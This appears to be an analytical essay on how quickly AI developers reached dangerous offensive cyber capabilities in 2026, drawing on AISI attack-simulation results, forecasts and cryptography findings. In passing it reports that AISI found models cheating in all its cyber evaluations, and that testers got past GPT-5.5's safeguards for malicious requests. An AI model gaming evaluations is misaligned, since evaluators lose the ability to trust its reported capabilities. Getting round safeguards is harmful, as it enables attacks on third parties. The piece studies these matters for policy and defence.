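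|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 7 April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | About 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 7 April | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview share a date because Anthropic had already given the stronger one to its partners on 7 April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used a weaker internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. People who said OpenAI had caught up were often comparing GPT-5.5 with that version.

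### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic had expected its rivals to take longer. On the day of the announcement, Axios's *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported a forecast by Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. In Axios's paraphrase, Graham expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in "as soon as six months or as far out as 18".

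Graham's prediction, taken literally, was about when a rival would release a similar model (between October 2026 and October 2027), not when a rival would have one. A restricted release should count, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

Axios soon updated the same article to report, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for release to a small group of companies. This cast doubt on the forecast. Others had also expected a longer gap. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind.

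How wrong the forecast was depends on which version of Mythos Preview a "similar" model has to match. After 16 days, OpenAI released a model similar to the early version, but GPT-5.5 fell short of the version that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the partners' version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

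By early September, five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which got full marks on a test of building attacks. The best models had still scored differently on that test in July. Even on the interpretation most favorable to Graham, a rival arrived about a month before his earliest date.

The error matters because defenders plan around such forecasts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described defenders' promised head start as disappearing faster than expected.

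### Ten attempts are too few

Ten failures by Opus 4.6 don't prove that it was incapable of a takeover. A model that completes the exercise 20% of the time has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of failing ten attempts in a row, and a model that completes it 26% of the time has a 5% chance. AISI gave some older models only five attempts with the full budget, and a model with a 20% success rate would fail all five about a third of the time.

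If the threshold is one completion in ten attempts, weak models can pass by luck. A model with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of passing, and one with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance.

The difference between 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 is very weak evidence of which model was better. With five completions between them, one model had to come out ahead. If both were equally good, the five completions would be split three to two, one way or the other, 70% of the time. Someone who initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for each model would conclude from these results that there was a 68% chance that Mythos Preview was more reliable.

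AISI would need about 300 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 20%. AISI puts the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 300 attempts would cost about $25,000, which is a small amount for a government.

The newer version's results are only somewhat clearer. It and GPT-5.5 completed nine attempts between them. If it were no better than GPT-5.5, it would have an 18% chance of making at least six of those nine completions. On Cooling Tower, the newer version completed three attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. If it were no better than one of those models, it would have an 11% chance of making all three completions between them.

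The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both averaged about 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This suggests that both April models were better than their predecessors, but it doesn't show which of the two was better. AISI's single-skill tasks don't show that either. Six of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed a token limit.

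More attempts would not show whether an earlier model could have finished with a larger token budget, since models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators also need to check how a model passed.

### Different thresholds, different winners

Anthropic was first by some reasonable thresholds and OpenAI by others. The dates below are when each developer announced or released its model.

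| Threshold | First developer | Next developer |
|---|---|---|
| One completion of The Last Ones | Anthropic, 7 April | OpenAI, 23 April |
| Six completions in ten attempts | Anthropic, 7 April | None by mid-May |
| One completion of Cooling Tower | Anthropic, 7 April | None by mid-May |
| General release of a model at this level | OpenAI, 23 April | Anthropic, 9 June |

For misuse by ordinary customers, the relevant date is general release. Anthropic's came on 9 June, 47 days after OpenAI's (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Even then, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 restricted and gave the public Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 2026).

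GPT-5.5 had safeguards too, but AISI's testers took only six hours to develop a way past them that worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For misuse risk, OpenAI's April release may therefore have mattered more than Anthropic's announcement, even though Anthropic had the stronger model.

A threshold based on cost could also favour OpenAI. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview had a success rate of about 92% at detecting flaws, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview was expensive, and giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

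If the hazardous capability is finding software flaws, rather than building attacks that exploit them, then possibly neither company was first in April. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a leap in building attacks but not in finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

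The organisations using Mythos Preview disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of that increase probably came from their searching harder. AISLE's test was easier than a real search if the models were told where to look.

### When each company had the capability

None of these dates shows when a developer first had the capability internally. AISI's list of posts places its first Mythos Preview report between 7 and 20 April, 10 to 23 days before its report on GPT-5.5. That gap depends partly on when each company gave AISI access and how long the tests took. The results for the stronger version of Mythos Preview came out five weeks after Anthropic's partners received the model.

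Both companies had their models before the public dates. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview internally and with a smaller group of outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions internal use of an unfinished version and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

The public dates are only weak evidence of which company had the capability first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each company first had it at some point between releasing its previous leading model and presenting the one that passed. For Anthropic, that period runs from 5 February to 7 April. For OpenAI, it runs from 5 March, when it released GPT-5.4 Pro, to 23 April. If all dates in each period are equally likely and the two companies' dates are independent, there is an 18% chance that OpenAI had the capability first, and the average gap between the two dates is 26 days.

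Those periods may be too short, since a company can release one model while withholding a better one. The internal gap could therefore have been a few days or several months.

### Why the public gap was only 16 days

Under the model of independent developers with constant success rates, a gap as short as 16 days is very unlikely. If the race began with GPT-4's release in March 2023, the wait for Mythos Preview was 70 times as long as the gap that followed. The chance of a gap this short relative to the wait is below 1 in 71, or 1.4%. If the race began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, the chance is still below 2.7%.

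A forecaster would have done better using the general leaderboard. Another developer had typically matched a new leading model after about ten weeks, and once after three. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level on general capability in early 2026. AISI thinks hacking skill comes largely from general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently. If that is right, developers whose models have similar general abilities should reach dangerous hacking ability at similar times. In the earlier model of a shared delay, a gap of 16 days would be average for two evenly matched developers if luck specific to each typically moved its date by about two weeks.

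Anthropic's longer estimate makes sense if it expected OpenAI to keep improving at the old pace. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a chart that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months, the lower end of Graham's range. This explanation is a guess, because Axios doesn't report how Graham arrived at his range. A forecast made this way would overlook that Anthropic's leap was also evidence that other developers could now make one.

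OpenAI did improve faster than before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both April models substantially exceeded that trend. The two companies may have accelerated in the same month for a shared reason, such as similar training methods or a new generation of chips, but with only two models, it could also be a coincidence.

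Computing power alone is a poor explanation for which developers reached this capability first. Similar amounts of it could help to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic got there at about the same time. But FutureSearch ranked Google and Meta above both of them on computing power, and neither was close on the evidence that Epoch AI collected. On CyScenarioBench, a test of completing whole attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because Gemini 3 Pro was several months older.

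OpenAI is even less likely to have built GPT-5.5 by learning from Mythos Preview itself. It was not among Anthropic's partners, and 16 days is too short to learn a new method and train a large model with it. If OpenAI did build on Anthropic's work, it must have learned from earlier models, publications or staff. The announcement could have led OpenAI to release GPT-5.5 sooner, which would have shortened the public gap without changing when either company had the capability.

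### The next developers

Moonshot was the first open-weight developer known to have passed. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the exercise in 1 of 10 attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The assessment doesn't name these models, so another developer may have passed before Moonshot.

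This was earlier than some people expected. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. Seven months after 7 April is early November.

By other measures, Moonshot was further behind. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. The most capable American models now averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, those models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. One completion in ten attempts is compatible with any success rate between about 0.3% and 45%.

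A low success rate is less reassuring when anyone can download the model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and someone with the weights can try as often as they like. With a 10% success rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. However, failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders, and the exercise doesn't simulate this.

Learning from the leaders is a more plausible explanation for Moonshot than for OpenAI, because Moonshot had more time and GPT-5.5 was on general release. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks. That would make sense if leading models refuse to produce the most dangerous material, leaving followers little of it to copy.

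Restricting access doesn't remove the risk of leaks. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The group could use the model without being able to build one, so it would not count as a second developer, but defenders would face the same danger.

AISI has since built harder exercises. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was easier than planned because a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal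 systems than AISI had intended. The network also had no active defenders.

This time, small samples are less of a problem. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only about two months earlier, failed every attempt. When ability rises this steeply, it hardly matters whether the threshold is one completion or nine in ten, because a single new model passes both. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the exercise to last much longer.

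OpenAI was the first developer to pass Zero Energy, but AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on it. A rival could therefore have reached the same level before OpenAI, or in the nearly three months between GPT-6 Astra's release and the results, without appearing in AISI's record.

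## Two developers find weaknesses in internet cryptography, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published, dates the findings only to "recent months", whereas AISI published a date for each success it observed.

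The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the "post-quantum" standards, which are newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose, and they are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

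The government had already hinted at this on 2 December, when the NSA (the US agency that makes and breaks codes) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies named no company or algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

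A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse said that was a question "for NSA".

The public therefore can't tell which company was first. The companies also haven't said whether they found the same weakness. Both have crossed the threshold "finds a new weakness in cryptography now in use", but perhaps only one has found the most dangerous weakness.

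### Narrowing down the dates

The only firm evidence for when the discoveries were made is that the companies confirmed the government's announcement on 2 December referred to them. Other clues suggest how much earlier they could have been made. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption.

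The government then asked the companies to pause this work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) places the request some weeks before early December, before rumours of a broken cipher began to spread online. Those rumours were circulating by 24 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies were withholding at least one "bombshell" for cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

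If the discoveries prompted the NSA's request for a pause, both companies had probably made them by mid-November. But fast progress alone could have worried the NSA enough to ask.

### Separate but not independent

The companies presumably used "separately" to mean that neither had copied the other. Their arrival times are still unlikely to be independent. Both companies train similar kinds of models with huge amounts of computing power and test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. They also have the same obvious targets, since a few algorithms protect most internet traffic. A shared difficulty or a shared shock could therefore have led them to reach the threshold at similar times without any contact.

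Each company could also see some of the other's progress. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI alarmed cryptographers by releasing more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. A rival that read those results would have had good reason to try its own models on cryptography.

The government may have linked the dates too. If it asked a company to stop before that company had found anything, the request would have delayed the work but also been a hint that there was something to find. The length of any delay is unclear. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company paused, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the joint statement as a sign that the two companies are still running tests.

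Knowing which weaknesses the two developers found might reveal more than knowing when they found them. If there were ten equally findable weaknesses and each developer found one at random, they would have a 10% chance of finding the same one. A match would suggest that they had used similar methods or that one weakness was much easier to find than the others.

### How surprising the coincidence is

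Suppose two developers are each certain to find a weakness at some point in a three-year period, with all dates equally likely and neither date depending on the other. Plot one date along the side of a square and the other along the bottom. The points where the dates are more than three months apart form two triangles, which fit together into a smaller square with sides 33/36 as long. The chance that the dates fall within three months of each other is therefore

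1 − (33/36)² = 16%.

One such coincidence is weak evidence of a link. Even if linked developers always arrived within three months of each other, the coincidence would multiply the odds of a link by only 1/0.16, or about 6, raising its probability from 50% to 86%. If linked developers arrived that close together only half the time, the probability would rise to 76%.

The three-month figure is also a guess. If the discoveries were up to six months apart, two independent developers would make them that close together 31% of the time. Other developers were also trying, and with five independent developers, the first two discoveries would fall within three months of each other 35% of the time.

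The length of the period matters even more. If the discoveries could have come at any time in a 30-year period, the chance of them falling within three months of each other would be only 1.7%. Choosing a three-year period already assumes that both developers had to wait for the models of the mid-2020s, which is a shared cause. The 16% figure is therefore useful only for testing whether something else brought the dates closer together.

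Joint disclosure makes discoveries look closer together than they were. If one company had found its weakness in June and the other in November, they could still have issued the same statement on the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of confusing warnings.

Discoveries that two developers make close together may also be more likely to become public, because a secret is harder to keep once two rivals know it. Suppose pairs of independent discoveries made within three months of each other always become public, and other pairs do so a quarter of the time. Out of 100 pairs, the public would hear about 16 or so close ones and 21 others, so about 43% of the pairs it hears about would be close. Hearing about one close pair would then raise the odds of a link by a factor of at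 most 2.3.

### Simultaneous discovery in science and industry

Scientists often make the same discovery separately. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 such "multiples", which he had studied with Elinor Barber. He argued that they are the normal pattern in science, because once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody is almost bound to make the discovery. Many multiples may go unrecorded because scientists drop their work when they learn that somebody else has made the discovery first.

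The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce many multiples. Imagine 1,000 discoveries that are ready to be made and 1,000 scientists who each pick one at random. The number of scientists who pick a given discovery approximately follows a *Poisson distribution*. With an average of μ scientists per discovery, the chance that exactly k of them pick it is

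exp(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

Here μ is 1, so 368 discoveries go to nobody, 368 go to one scientist and 264 go to two or more.

| Scientists making the same discovery | Merton's count | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The totals match only because the example has 1,000 discoveries, but the numbers of pairs, triples and quadruples do test the model, and they fit well. So a long list of multiples doesn't prove that scientists' choices are linked. The poor fit in the last row suggests that some discoveries were much easier to make than others, although historians may also be more likely to notice a discovery that six people claim. Price's model also has no dates. It assumes that all 1,000 discoveries become possible together, which could be what makes the discoverers' dates correlated.

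Patent records show that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. To find modern cases, Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched 4.2 million documents from American patent examiners. They looked for applications that an examiner had partly rejected because another firm had filed for the same invention less than 18 months earlier. The patent office normally keeps applications secret for that long, so the second firm probably didn't know when it filed that it had lost the race.

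Between 10% and 11% of patents were in such races. In 2005, the share ranged from 4.9% in biotechnology to 15.7% in computing. These figures leave out races in which a firm gave up early, so near-simultaneous invention is common, especially in computing, the industry closest to AI.

The winner of a close race may not be the better firm. When two firms filed patent applications within six months of each other, the winners and losers looked so similar beforehand that Thompson and Kuhn treat the order as random. The largest firms won and lost about equally often.

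Establishing who was first can take years, even with access to both sides' evidence. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first to file, and the patent office settled disputes in "interference" cases. It opened more than 1,400 such cases between 1988 and 1993. *An Empirical Investigation of Patent Races* (Cohen and Ishii, 2005) studied a random sample of 624 cases with 1,331 applicants. The average case took 623 days, and those the office's judges had to decide took three and a half years.

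Cohen and Ishii warn that two firms can duplicate each other's research without deliberately racing. They also note that large companies appear unusually often in these disputes, probably because they set similar goals. OpenAI and Anthropic also had similar goals.

The two studies disagree about where races are common. Cohen and Ishii find them in industries with strong patent rights, whereas Thompson and Kuhn find the fewest in biotechnology, where patents are strong. One explanation is that an interference case typically cost more than $650,000 in legal fees, so firms had little reason to fight over weak patents. Cohen and Ishii argue against this explanation, but it shows that how coincidences are discovered can affect where they seem to happen.

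### The inventors nobody knew about

The public record has named the wrong inventors in cryptography before. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that now includes the NCSC, realised that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. This idea, *public-key cryptography*, is now essential to internet security. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, but GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

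In 1976, the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997.

For 21 years, anyone relying on the public record would have named the wrong inventors and dated the idea about six years too late. They would also have missed the gap of about four years between Cocks and RSA, because they knew about only the later discovery.

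An intelligence agency or a Chinese developer may have found the 2026 weaknesses before OpenAI and Anthropic did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which suggests that GCHQ, at least, hadn't known about it. But an agency that had been using such a weakness would also have a reason to call it new. Secrets seem harder to keep at AI companies than they were at GCHQ, though, since rumours about the 2026 discoveries were public within months.

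### Forecasting without exact dates

A forecaster can still use an arrival known only to have happened before some date. Let F(t) be the probability, under a given model, that a developer has arrived by time t. If the developer is known only to have arrived before t, the probability of that observation is F(t). If it is known to have arrived between s and t, the probability is F(t) − F(s). The forecaster then chooses the success rate that makes all the observations together most probable.

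For example, suppose three independent developers have been trying for two years with the same constant success rate, λ. Two have announced successes without giving dates, and the third has announced nothing. If developers always announce their successes, the probability of this is proportional to

(1 − exp(−2λ))² × exp(−2λ),

which is highest when λ is 0.55 per year. But the third developer may be hiding a success. If each success has only an 80% chance of becoming public, the best estimate rises to 0.90 per year. The hidden models in Fudenberg and Koh's races would cause the same problem, so a forecaster has to estimate how often developers keep quiet.

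When a capability is equally difficult for all developers, learning that one of them has reached it can be almost as informative as learning when. In the earlier example, the capability is either easy or hard, with success rates of 1 and 0.1 per year. Suppose that after six months, a forecaster learns that developer A has succeeded, but not when, and knows nothing about developer B. The chance that A would have succeeded by then is 39% if the capability is easy and 5% if it is hard, so the probability that it is easy rises from 50% to 89%. Knowing the exact date would have put that probability between 86% and 91%. Learning of A's success also raises the probability that B has succeeded from 22% to 36%.

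Undated discoveries are much less useful for working out who was first. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's discoveries were each equally likely at any time between the start of June and 2 December, each company has a 50% chance of having been first. If the dates were also independent, the gap between them would average two months, with a 75% chance of being under three months. If the dates were linked, the gap would probably be shorter, but that wouldn't help identify which company was first.

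Defenders may care more about when the next developer reaches this capability. ChinaTalk put Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones in general capability. If the same lag applies to cryptography, and the first discovery came between June and November 2026, a Chinese developer would find similar weaknesses between December 2026 and June 2027. The lag could be longer, since the American models were unreleased, or shorter if somebody steals the research.

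A weakness in encryption doesn't necessarily let anyone read people's messages. VandeHei reports that the American companies haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

Even so, the NCSC's deadline for moving the highest-priority systems to post-quantum methods is the end of 2030, more than three years after the latest of these dates. Moving a system after its data has been copied also can't protect those copies. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.
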